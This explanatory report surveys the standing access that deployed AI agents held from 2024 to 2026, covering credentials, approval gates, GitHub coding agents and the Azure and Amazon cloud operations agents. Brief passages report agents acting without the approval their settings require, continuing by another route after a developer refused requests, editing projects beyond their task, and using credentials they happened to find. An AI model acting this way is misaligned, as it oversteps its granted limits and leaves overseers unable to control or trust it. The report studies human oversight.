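# Standing access held by deployed AI agents, 2024 to 2026

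## What standing access is and how an AI agent comes to hold it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as programs that search a database, edit a file or send a payment. Standing access is access that stays in force between tasks until someone withdraws it. If a programmer lets an agent delete one file, the permission covers only that action, but an agent with an account on a company's billing system has standing access, because the account will still work next month unless someone closes it.

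From 2024 to 2026, companies and governments gave AI agents lasting access to code, cloud systems, payments, customer records and official workflows. Measuring how much access AI systems hold, and of what kind, takes more than counting these grants, because they differ. Some allow only reading, while others include write access, which is permission to change, create or delete something. Some are unused, and some exist only in a product announcement. The amount and kind of access help determine whether the grants together give AI systems a footing, meaning a position inside institutions that rests on the access they hold there.

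### From the model to the system it changes

On its own, a language model only produces text. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions, turns some of that text into action. The model writes a call to a tool, the harness runs the call and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants its access. The system the agent acts on has its own logins and rules about who may do what.

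Suppose a shop that sells garden tools online wants its prices to follow its suppliers' costs. Its agent runs on one company's model inside another company's harness. The shop is the deployer, and its price list is on an outside e-commerce platform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that it is common for these roles to be split among different companies.

Any link in this chain can stop a price change. The model may decline to write the call, or the harness may offer no tool for it. But the agent still has permission if the platform would accept the change from its account. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do. They add that tasks running on the same model can have different identities and grants, so knowing which model a firm uses reveals little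 about what it can change there.

Many harnesses reach outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation a year later (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). A service that supports MCP describes its tools in a common format, so any compatible agent can find and call them. The service uses existing login standards to decide which callers to admit.

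### Three routes to a credential

A system grants access to a caller that has a credential, which is a key, token or role that the system accepts as proof that the caller may act. An agent can get a credential in three ways.

An agent can gain access through a session that a person has signed in to. For example, a shop's manager logs in to the platform and lets the agent work in the open browser window. The agent can then do anything the manager can, including issuing refunds and managing staff accounts, and the platform's records attribute its actions to the manager. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) reports that agents often work this way. The white paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argues against the practice because investigators cannot later distinguish the agent's calls from the person's. Agents that click through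 a visual interface also bypass the controls a service has built into its programming interface.

An administrator can also issue a token, a string of characters that the harness sends with each request. The crudest kind, an API key, works for anyone who holds it. Many services instead use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access without giving it a password. The platform shows the manager a page listing the permissions the application is requesting, the manager agrees, and the platform issues a token limited to those permissions. Such a token can identify the agent as well as the manager. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an "on-behalf-of" exchange in which the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the authorisation server returns a new token that names each of them in a separate field. The platform can then record that the pricing agent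 acted on the manager's behalf.

An administrator can also give the agent its own account by creating an identity called, say, "pricing-agent" and assigning it a role. Companies have long run ordinary software under such service accounts. South considers the most likely near-term pattern in enterprises to be a service account extended to include the agent's model, provider and version. Because the account is separate from any employee's, an administrator can tell the agent's actions from a colleague's and shut the agent off without locking the colleague out. The account also keeps working when employees are away or have left, so the access can remain after everyone who remembers why the shop granted it is gone.

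Standards for agent identity and authorization are unfinished. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry basic questions, including how to issue and revoke an agent's keys and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, MCP maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list agent identity among the priorities for coming releases.

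### Scope, role and expiry

A scope is a limit written into a token, such as "read products" or "write prices". A role is a bundle of permissions attached to an account. If an administrator adds refunds to the "price editor" role, every account with that role can issue them, including the agent's. Neither scopes nor roles can be more specific than the system allows. If the platform offers a single scope for editing products, an agent that only needs to change prices can also delete stock. Scopes cap what an application may do for a user but, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, they do not define what that user may do.

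Security engineers aim for least privilege, which means granting no more access than a task needs. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is hard with agents because the user states a goal, the agent picks the steps as it goes, and two paths to the same goal may use different resources. A deployer who cannot foresee the path has a reason to grant more access than the task turns out to need.

An agent can have standing access even if its token expires after an hour, because the harness may hold a second token used only to fetch new ones, with nobody present. South notes that long-running tasks outlast their first tokens and so need some renewal of this kind. A better test of standing access than the expiry date is whether the access continues if nobody does anything, since one-off access would end by itself.

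Revoking a token stops new calls, but Zhou and Zhang point out that it may not stop a message already in a queue, erase a copy of data the agent read earlier, or halt a second agent still working on part of the job. South recommends deleting the agent's identity from every connected system, the way a company removes an employee's accounts when they leave. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the app offered no way to revoke it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it. The only remedies the researchers found were the operating system's own controls, where those existed, or uninstalling the app.

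### Approval gates and levels of autonomy

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it. Under the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, but the protocol leaves the form of that interaction to each application. The gate is therefore often in the harness, and the platform that receives the call may have no way to detect whether anyone looked at it.

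A setting that requires approval does not always mean that a person approves each action. When Michael and Roesner examined Anthropic's Claude chatbot, it offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. Under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking, and in one case it created an email draft after treating the user's request as implied consent. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave users no permissions to set.

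Developers are moving away from constant permission prompts, partly because users may approve them out of habit. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that a model would review actions by default on several plans. The company takes the figure as a sign of habit, though it grants that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% doesn't measure how many bad actions users approved. The code editor Cursor has a similar reviewer, which blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and in only about 7% of chats in that mode is the user interrupted at all. A model reviewer may well catch more bad actions than a bored human does, but it is not an approval gate in the sense used here, because no person decides.

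How much a person takes part can vary a good deal even where permissions stay the same. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and sort it into five levels by the user's role:

1. As **operator**, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
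2. As **collaborator**, the user shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
3. As **consultant**, the user gives preferences and expert advice while the agent leads.
4. As **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear or reaches a consequential step that needs consent.
5. As **observer**, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

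Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define roughly as an agent's capacity to act, including the tools it can use. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. Their autonomy levels therefore don't measure access. An observer-level agent may hold a read-only key, and an operator-level assistant may be working inside an administrator's session.

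The level can also drift. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Feng and colleagues worry that at the approver level, a user who has stopped paying attention may approve requests without reviewing them.

### Six questions, and a pricing agent

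A description of any agent's access needs to answer six questions. For the garden-tool shop, the answers might run as follows.

| Question | The shop's pricing agent |
|---|---|
| What can the agent change? | Any of 4,000 prices. It cannot add or delete products or issue refunds. |
| Under whose identity does it act? | Its own account, "pricing-agent", with the role "price editor". |
| For how long? | Until someone removes the account. Its hourly token renews itself. |
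| What waits for approval? | Any single change above 10%. Smaller changes take effect at once. |
| How much is the access used? | About 300 price changes a week, of which the manager sees five or six. |
| Who can withdraw it, and how fast? | The shop's administrator, within a minute, though a batch already in the queue will still run. |

The approval rule tests each price change separately, so ten successive cuts of 9% would take a £50 spade down to £19.47 without any of them going to the manager. Zhou and Zhang survey research systems that try to catch such combinations by checking an agent's call history or holding it to a budget. The rule is also weaker if only the harness enforces it, because the account can still set any price down to a penny, and a fault in the harness is enough to let that happen. If the platform enforces the rule, the account cannot make a cut above the limit without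 approval.

Besides the shop's administrator, the platform can halt the agent by suspending the account, and the model's developer can halt it by cutting off the model. But cutting off the model leaves the credential valid, so the shop could connect a different model the same afternoon with the same access.

### Access granted, used and advertised

The shop has given its agent permission to change 4,000 prices, and the agent changes 300 in a week. The vendor's website may advertise an agent that runs the whole store. Access granted, access used and access advertised are different quantities, so a figure for one cannot be used for another. A sales page shows what a vendor offers, but not whether any customer has turned it on.

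Permission documents, such as manuals, role definitions and contracts, are the best evidence of access granted. They show what a role allows and who can change it, but not how often an agent uses that access. They can also be wrong about the product, as the "Needs approval" setting was. An agent can also exceed the access it was granted. Anthropic designed its model reviewer to catch several dangers, including an agent using a credential it happened to find to finish a task.

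Activity counts show how agents use their access. They come mostly from the companies that sell the agents, and they depend heavily on the unit counted. When Anthropic studied its business customers' traffic, it counted individual tool calls and could not reconstruct how they joined into longer sequences. That method would count the ten cuts to the price of the spade as ten small, reversible edits. Some large totals are evidence of building activity rather than access. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that developers downloaded MCP's software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, but that figure does not show what the resulting agents are allowed to change.

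Incident reports are the rarest of the three kinds of evidence, but the strongest evidence of what an agent was able to do. An agent that deleted a database had the power to delete it, regardless of its documentation, and no safeguard stopped it in time. The reports are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because organisations have little reason to publish a failure that nobody outside noticed. The companies involved also have an interest in who gets blamed.

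## Coding agents on GitHub

GitHub is the largest platform where software developers store code and agree on changes to it. Coding agents, the AI agents that write and change software, are easier for outsiders to observe there than most other agents, because much of the code is public and the platform records who submitted each change. What outsiders can learn from those records about an agent's access depends on how a change gets from someone's computer to a live system.

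### How a change becomes running software

A repository is a project's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one saved set of changes, with its author's name and a short message. Developers usually make commits on their own computers and then push, or upload, them to GitHub. They keep unfinished work on a branch, a parallel version of the project, so that it does not affect the default branch. The default branch, usually named "main", is the version everyone relies on.

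A pull request is a proposal to bring one branch's changes into another. GitHub shows the changed lines, colleagues can comment or approve, and automated tests can run. Merging the pull request adds the changes to the default branch. In many companies, a merge also starts a program that builds the software and installs it on the live servers without further human action.

Branch protection rules control what can enter a branch. An administrator can require every change to main to go through a pull request, pass tests, and be approved by one or more people. A new repository has no such rules unless its organisation applies them to all its repositories. Without them, any person or agent with write access can push directly to main.

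### Access on a developer's machine and through a GitHub app

Suppose a developer at the garden-tool shop wants an agent to fix how the shop's website calculates delivery costs. The developer can run an agent on their own computer or give the job to one on a vendor's servers.

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can all run in a terminal, where a developer types commands. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests thinking of Anthropic's agent as "Claude Computer" because it can do far more than edit code when it has full access to a machine. A terminal agent starts with the permissions of the person who launched it. It can read and edit that person's files, install software, run commands and use any credentials on the machine, which may include keys to the company's cloud servers.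 The agent's software can narrow this access by asking before certain actions or by running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine. These limits are settings on the developer's side, and GitHub does not enforce them.

A coding agent normally pushes changes with the developer's GitHub credential, so it can reach any repository that the credential can access. An organization's administrator cannot block the agent from GitHub without also blocking the developer.

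Hosted agents, such as GitHub's Copilot agent, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin, usually get access through a GitHub app, which has its own identity. An owner of the GitHub organisation installs the app, chooses which repositories it can reach, and accepts a list of permissions, such as reading or writing code and pull requests. The app's tokens expire after an hour, but it can renew them, so its access lasts until an owner suspends or uninstalls it.

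An app with permission to write code can merge pull requests and write to any unprotected branch. (Changing the files that define GitHub's automated builds requires an additional permission.) A vendor that wants its agent only to propose changes must therefore add its own limit or rely on the customer's branch protection. GitHub limits its own agent, which can create commits and push them to a dedicated branch but cannot push directly to the default branch (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*).

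Hosted agents don't need a developer to start each task. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that Copilot's automations can now learn from their results and propose changes for developers to approve.

GitHub can also stop many agents at once, and it did so by accident on 17 August 2026. According to *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, a data centre component could not keep up with record traffic, and the platform had problems for more than seven hours. Cursor reported that its own automations and cloud agents were disrupted for six hours and six minutes.

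### Where a person can still stop a change

A person may review the delivery-cost fix at several points. On the developer's computer, the harness may prompt the developer for approval before editing a file or pushing. On GitHub, a colleague may have to approve the pull request. After the merge, the shop can hold the release until a named person approves it.

All of these checks are optional. Developers can choose a mode that skips the prompts. A repository's administrator can set the number of required approvals to zero, or exempt particular people and apps from the rules. GitHub's auto-merge feature merges a pull request once it meets the requirements, so if the only requirement is a passing test, a change can reach main without anyone having looked at it. Even where approval is required, an agent can add commits after a person has approved the pull request, and the approval still counts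 unless the administrator has set GitHub to cancel approvals when that happens.

GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. When a developer's local agent opens one, the developer is the author, so any required approval has to come from a second person. But when a hosted agent opens one, the app is the author, and the developer who asked for the work may be able to approve it alone, unless the vendor or the organisation forbids that.

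Branch protection covers only the code. An agent with a key to a live database can change it without a pull request, so preventing deletions such as the one at PocketOS, covered later, requires other safeguards.

新智元 reports that GitHub's stated principle is that unreviewed changes must stay out of the main branch. Practice on public repositories is looser. Amplifying, which tracks the public output of coding agents, sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from 30 July to 28 August 2026 for the December 2026 edition of its *State of the Coding Agent Market*. To keep personal experiments from dominating the sample, it included only repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). No human reviewer appeared on 56% of the pull requests.

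In a slightly earlier sample, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) found that people had reviewed 79.5% of pull requests from GitHub Copilot, 70.7% from Cursor, 44.4% from Claude Code and 32% each from Codex and Devin. These figures understate how often a person checked the code, because Amplifying's *Methodology* only counts reviewers who are neither the author nor a bot. A developer who runs Claude Code, reads the result and merges it is usually the author, so the pull request counts as unreviewed. If the same developer reviews a pull request opened by Copilot's bot, it counts as reviewed. Some of the gap between Copilot and Claude Code may therefore be due to whose name the pull request is under. This can't explain all the differences between products, since Devin also works under its own identity and has one of the lowest rates. The sample had 268 pull requests spread over several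 agents, so each rate is based on a few dozen cases at best.

Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that an agent's pull request goes through the same review and merge process as any other. In a repository with no required reviewer, that process may consist of the author clicking the merge button. Devin's pull requests took a median of 20 minutes to merge without a reviewer and 1.82 hours with one.

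### How developers decide on permission requests

A permission prompt on the developer's computer is only a check if the developer reads it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden and most at large companies. They then used the findings to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The questions about permissions went to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or were unsure whether they had.

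Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read approval requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers suspect is an underestimate because the figure is self-reported. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. The study cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, close to the 97% that Anthropic reported in August.

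Respondents did distinguish between kinds of request:

| Request or setting | Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent runs in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges | Check more carefully | 76.6% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
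| Full administrator rights on the machine | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Working circumstances can override these stated intentions. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing that the code worked and shipping it without reading any of it. In the survey, 40.2% said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

Two of the interviews show how permissions can fail to reflect what the user wanted. One developer, debugging with Codex, refused several of its requests. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Another developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permission allowed but the task did not include.

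Writing rules in advance may not stop agents from overreaching. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than individual prompts or automatic review by a model. A human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so its percentages are not estimates for the whole profession. Even so, they are evidence against treating a prompt as equivalent to a decision.

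### How much agents submit

Published figures for the share of code that comes from agents range from under 1% to over 40%. They measure different things, and most are minimums.

GitHub's own count has the widest coverage. For its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub counted pull requests first drafted by an agent it could detect. The report's activity totals generally include both private and public repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub said activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved, but did not attribute the increase to any single cause.

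Other counts rely on marks that agents leave in public code. Claude Code, for instance, by default adds a line to its commits naming Claude as co-author. O'Laughlin and colleagues estimated Claude Code's share of public commits, and AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) did the same for two separate weeks. Amplifying searches public GitHub for 34 agents, 22 of which leave marks. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, examined about 24,000 commits to fifteen established open-source projects. A wider scan covered 5,682 repositories behind the software packages that most other software depends on.

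| Count | Unit and population | Period | Agent or AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Focus | Public commits, Claude Code only | Week of 29 September 2025 | 0.7% |
| AI Focus | Public commits, Claude Code only | Week of 16 March 2026 | 4.5% |
| O'Laughlin and colleagues | Public commits, Claude Code only | Early February 2026 | 4% |
| RedMonk | Commits to 15 projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
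| Critical repositories | Commits to 5,682 repositories | August 2025 | 0.48% |
| Critical repositories | Commits to 5,682 repositories | July 2026 | 5.32% |
| Amplifying | 1,990 recent public pull requests | Late November 2026 | 17.8% |
| GitHub | Pull requests, public and private | March 2026 | 17% |
| GitHub | Pull requests, public and private | September 2026 | Over 40% |

Private code accounts for part of the spread in these counts. GitHub counted 110 million agent-started pull requests in September. In late October, the six agents in Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) together had about 2.1 million marked public pull requests a week, or roughly 9 million a month. Most of the pull requests GitHub detects must therefore be in private repositories or lack a mark that an outsider can find.

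Products also differ in how often they mark their work. Gemini CLI does not sign its work by default, and Codex leaves no public trace when it runs on a developer's machine. Developers can switch attribution off, and squash merging, a common way of combining several commits into one, removes it. In its best-known figure, the December edition attributes 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. Because of these gaps, the 83% is Claude Code's share of marked work only. It also isn't the share of one model family, which a later section covers, because several products can run more than one developer's models. GitHub's new Copilot Fusion, for example, picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a task.

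GitHub's detection also has gaps, and the company describes its figure as a floor. If the 110 million pull requests with a detected agent were over 40% of September's total and about six times March's number, then pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from around 90 million to as many as 165 million. Either people began opening far more pull requests within six months, or many of these were also the work of agents.

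The totals also depend heavily on the unit counted. GitHub engineers cited by 新智元 say that agents commit at almost every step, whereas people tend to commit after finishing a piece of work. Replit Agent saves a commit for every prompt and never opens a pull request, so it adds 9 million to a count of commits and nothing to a count of pull requests. Amplifying's total of 225.8 million combines commits and pull requests, so the company advises against using it to rank the products closely.

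The type of project explains most of the gap between the two open-source scans. The two kinds of marker that RedMonk looked for appear in 0.54% of non-merge commits in its fifteen projects and in 3.57% of those in the critical repositories over the same half-year. Searching for more kinds of marker adds only about half a percentage point in either group. RedMonk deliberately favoured projects in C, an older programming language, and two of its fifteen projects supplied 73% of the marked commits. Marked commits are also concentrated in the critical set, where ten repositories account for 40.8% of a year's total and the median active repository has none. A study by Robbes and colleagues, which Amplifying cites as a check on its own work, found signs of agent use in 22% to 29% of established active projects by February 2026, but it counts a project with one agent commit the same as a project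 with thousands.

Amplifying's totals need particular care. The Index gives Claude Code 104.9 million units as of 9 June 2026, while Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026) gives 12.5 million for the same date. The December edition shows Jules falling from about 27,000 pull requests a week in late October to 9, and the Copilot agent from about 13,000 to 170. Its text still describes Jules as growing fast, so a fault in the data collection is more likely than a collapse in use. The 17.8% is also lower than Amplifying's other recent figures, which include 32.5% in a sample through late September and 30.1% of October's pull requests across 32 programming languages. A random sample of 1,990 would rarely be wrong by more than two percentage points, but this one came from only two moments, and the mix of pull requests may vary by hour.

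None of these counts measures how much access agents have been given. Anyone can copy a public repository, change the copy and send a pull request to the original without write access to it. An agent's pull request may therefore be an outsider's suggestion that the project never accepts. The volume of pull requests still burdens maintainers, and GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) lists a new setting that lets them cap the number of open pull requests from some users. A merged change is better evidence that an agent's work took effect, though a person may have merged it.

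### The 20% forecast and the developers' own code

In February 2026, O'Laughlin and colleagues predicted that Claude Code would account for more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of the year. Amplifying's December edition attributes 3.8 million commits to Claude Code in the week of 23 November. That is 6.6% of AI Focus's latest weekly total for public commits, 57.8 million, which dates from March. Testing the prediction requires a current total, which would make the share smaller if commits have grown since March. They almost certainly have, since GitHub's September count for public and private code was more than five times that of a year earlier.

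Amplifying's late October data gives a weekly figure of 11.5 million for Claude Code, apparently also commits. That is about 20% of the March total and would make the forecast achievable, but it is hard to reconcile with Amplifying's overall totals, which rose by only 11.7 million between the November and December editions, from 214.1 million to 225.8 million. Four weeks at 11.5 million would have added 46 million, and even four weeks at 3.8 million would have added about 15 million.

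Pull requests are a steadier measure. Claude Code's mark was on 16.9% of the public pull requests in Amplifying's late November sample, and on 17.5% of all public pull requests opened on 30 November. By these counts, the forecast had not come true by 1 December. The real share may already be above 20%, since every count misses unmarked work. GitHub's figure for all agents together is 40% of pull requests.

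The highest share of AI-written code comes from Anthropic. O'Laughlin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as writing in January 2026 that the product and the model Opus 4.5 write "pretty much 100%" of his team's code. They also report that four engineers built Claude Cowork in ten days, with Claude Code writing most of it. Cherny's figure covers only the team that builds Claude Code, which has good reason to use it heavily, so it cannot be generalized to the whole company or to other developers. It also does not show how much of the code a person read before it was merged.

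## Operations agents in Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds

After merging new code, many companies run it on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon Web Services (AWS). Monitoring software tracks errors and response times and raises an alert when a figure crosses a limit. An on-call engineer then finds and fixes the cause. Cloud Marathoner's Journey's *Calling SRE Agents for the Rescue!* (2026), a beginners' introduction to this work, describes an engineer whose phone goes off at 3 a.m. and who spends forty minutes searching dashboards, logs and deployment records. Some teams get more than a thousand alerts a day.

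The repair is often a single command. Restarting a program clears a fault that built up while it ran. Scaling adds or removes computers, and rolling back replaces the newest version of the software with an earlier one. Reconfiguring changes settings, such as which network addresses can reach a database.

These commands change the live service immediately, with no pull request for a colleague to review, and each can also do harm. Scaling to zero switches the service off, so an account with these rights can take a company offline even if it cannot edit the company's code. A rollback can bring back a security flaw that the newer version had fixed, and a wrong network setting can lock out every customer or expose private data.

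### The account behind Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent has been generally available since March 2026. It runs on models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the customer picks the provider during set-up, according to the blogger msandbu in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (2026).

Azure creates a managed identity along with each agent. This is an account for software whose credentials Azure looks after, so nobody has to store a password or key. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the account has no permissions until the customer assigns it one or more resource groups, which are named collections of servers, databases and other resources. The customer also picks one of two permission levels:

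- **Reader** lets the agent view resources, logs and performance figures.
- **Privileged** adds "contributor" roles, which allow changes, for each type of resource that the agent detects in the groups.

What a Privileged agent can change therefore depends partly on what the resource group contains. If a group contains programs running on Azure Container Apps, the agent gets a role that lets it change them.

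Even a Reader agent has some write access. At both levels, Microsoft lists the Monitoring Contributor role, which lets the agent acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings. The role covers the whole subscription, which can contain many resource groups. A Reader agent at the garden-tool shop could close the alert reporting a failed checkout, even though it could not restart the checkout.

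When the agent's own roles don't allow an action, it can ask to use a person's permissions through an on-behalf-of exchange. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role and a work or school account can approve the request. Afterwards the agent returns to its own identity and does not keep the person's permissions. This access is temporary, but the administrator's permissions may be much wider than anything the company would give the agent permanently.

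The agent's own access lasts until someone changes it. According to Microsoft's instructions, a customer can add roles one at a time but cannot remove individual permissions, only entire resource groups. An administrator who wants to end the agent's control over one database would have to remove the whole group from the agent's access, and the agent could no longer see anything else in that group.

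### One incident under four settings

A separate setting puts the agent in review mode or autonomous mode. According to Microsoft, a person must approve the agent's proposed actions in review mode, while in autonomous mode, sub-agents that the customer has approved in advance act on their own. It recommends autonomous mode for repeatable jobs such as restarting unhealthy services, scaling, and rolling back failed deployments. Customers can extend the agent with runbooks (written repair procedures), which Microsoft says can run commands against any Azure service.

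Suppose the fix to the shop's delivery costs contains a mistake, and the checkout starts failing at 2 a.m. The alert triggers the agent, which reads the logs and deployment history. It finds that the errors began minutes after the new release and concludes that the shop should return to the previous version. The permission level and the mode determine what happens next.

| Level | Mode | What happens to the rollback | Whose permissions it uses |
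|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Review | The agent proposes it and waits for an administrator | The administrator's |
| Reader | Autonomous | The agent lacks the role, so it still has to ask an administrator | The administrator's |
| Privileged | Review | The agent waits for approval, then rolls back | Its own |
| Privileged | Autonomous | The agent rolls back at once, and the team finds out afterwards | Its own |

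If the agent has only Reader access, the checkout stays broken until an administrator wakes up, whichever mode the shop has chosen. That gives a small company a reason to choose Privileged access even if it would rather not.

Azure enforces the Reader level, so an attempted rollback would fail even if the agent's software had a fault. In review mode, a Privileged agent's account already has permission to roll back, and the harness holds the action until someone approves it. This difference matters more when an agent has sub-agents, which, according to msandbu, share the main agent's identity but can each run in a different mode. If the shop grants a role so that one sub-agent can roll back releases by itself, all of them get that role.

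Administrators can also mark individual actions as allowed, blocked or needing approval. Microsoft's *Beyond the pilot* (2026) illustrates this with an invented incident. An alert fires at 2:07 a.m., and a checkout team's agent traces the fault to another team's network gateway. That team's own agent finds a recent configuration change and recommends undoing it. An engineer approves the rollback in a group chat, and the service has recovered by 2:21. The example shows how Microsoft intends people to use the product, but it is not evidence of typical repair times.

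In a guide to preparing web servers for the agent, Microsoft says that teams are comfortable letting it read logs and settings but more cautious about letting it act, and that they typically start with read-only access.

### What Microsoft's figures count

Microsoft also uses its own agent heavily. At the product's general release in March 2026, Microsoft reported more than 1,300 agents deployed across its own services, over 35,000 incidents mitigated and more than 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) put the figures at over 3,000 internal services and more than 1.5 million incidents processed by 25 August, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention.

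The March figure of 35,000 counts incidents that agents mitigated, meaning that they stopped or reduced the harm, while the August figure of 1.5 million counts incidents that agents processed. An agent could process an incident by reading the alert, matching it to a known problem and passing it to an engineer, so the August total may include many incidents in which the agent changed nothing. The 43-fold difference is therefore not a reliable measure of how much use grew in those five months. The deployment figures are also hard to compare, because the March figure counts agents and the August figure counts services, and one agent may look after several services.

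"Up to 50%" is a maximum, perhaps the rate for the best-performing service or type of incident, so it does not show that agents resolved 750,000 incidents alone. An average would be more useful. Agents may also resolve incidents without repairing anything, since many alerts are false alarms or clear up by themselves. Closing one of these takes only the monitoring role that even a Reader agent has.

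These are the vendor's own figures, and both announcements invite customers to try the product. Neither gives the share of agents with Privileged access or in autonomous mode, which is needed to estimate how much write access is in use. The hours saved are modest, at about 15 a month for each of the 1,300 agents. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) puts Microsoft's operations at "thousands of services" and millions of deployments, which is too vague to show what fraction the agent covers.

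The customer results that Microsoft cites mostly concern diagnosis. The software company InEight reported an 80% reduction in incident investigation time, and Ecolab cut its performance alerts from 30 to 40 a day to under 10. An agent that mainly reads data could produce either result.

### An agent identity, and access to other clouds

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced that each Azure SRE Agent could have its own agent identity in Entra, the service that manages accounts for Microsoft's business customers. The feature is in preview. Each agent already had its own managed identity, a general type of account that ordinary software also uses. An Entra Agent ID marks the account as an AI agent's and connects it to Agent 365, Microsoft's product for overseeing agents. A security team with dozens of agents can manage them together without searching for them among other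 software accounts.

Even with the identity, an agent can change only what its assigned roles allow in Azure. A second preview feature extends its influence by letting it ask other teams' agents for help. Each agent accepts requests only from callers its team has approved, which it recognises by their Entra identities. In Microsoft's invented incident, the checkout agent had no access to the faulty gateway, but its request led to the repair. An engineer on the gateway's team approved the change, but a team could choose to let its agent make such repairs without approval, in which case a list of the requesting agent's roles would understate its influence.

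At Ignite, Microsoft also previewed connections from the agent to AWS and Google Cloud. The agent signs in with its Azure identity and gets whatever permissions the customer has granted it in those clouds. On Google Cloud it begins with read access. Someone who removes the agent's Azure resource groups would still have to deal with its AWS role separately. The AWS logs can record which SRE agent made a call, but the session name stays the same across investigations, so an auditor cannot use it to identify which incident the agent was working on.

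Microsoft has also introduced a version without standing access. From the Azure Container Apps website, a developer can open a debugging session in which the agent uses the developer's own identity, asks before reading anything and cannot change resources. Azure deletes the isolated environment when the session ends. But the developer can set up a permanent agent from within the session.

### AWS DevOps Agent began by reading

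Amazon's equivalent started with much less write access. AWS launched AWS DevOps Agent as a preview on 2 December 2025 (AWS, 2025) and made it generally available at the end of March 2026. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, an alert or support ticket can start an investigation automatically. The agent then identifies a likely cause and proposes a repair.

To investigate, the agent takes on a role in the customer's AWS account, which AWS advised customers to make read-only. The role lets the agent read configurations, performance figures and logs. For Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes a view-only permission that the customer can revoke or restrict to part of the system. AWS later added cost reports and dedicated network connections to the agent's standard policy, with read permissions only, according to Classmethod's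 *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026).

There are a few exceptions. When a customer activates the agent through AWS Support, AWS gives the agent's role permission to create one other role, for the search tool that the agent uses to map the account. The agent can also open support cases and post its code reviews as comments on pull requests, but none of these permissions would let it restart a server.

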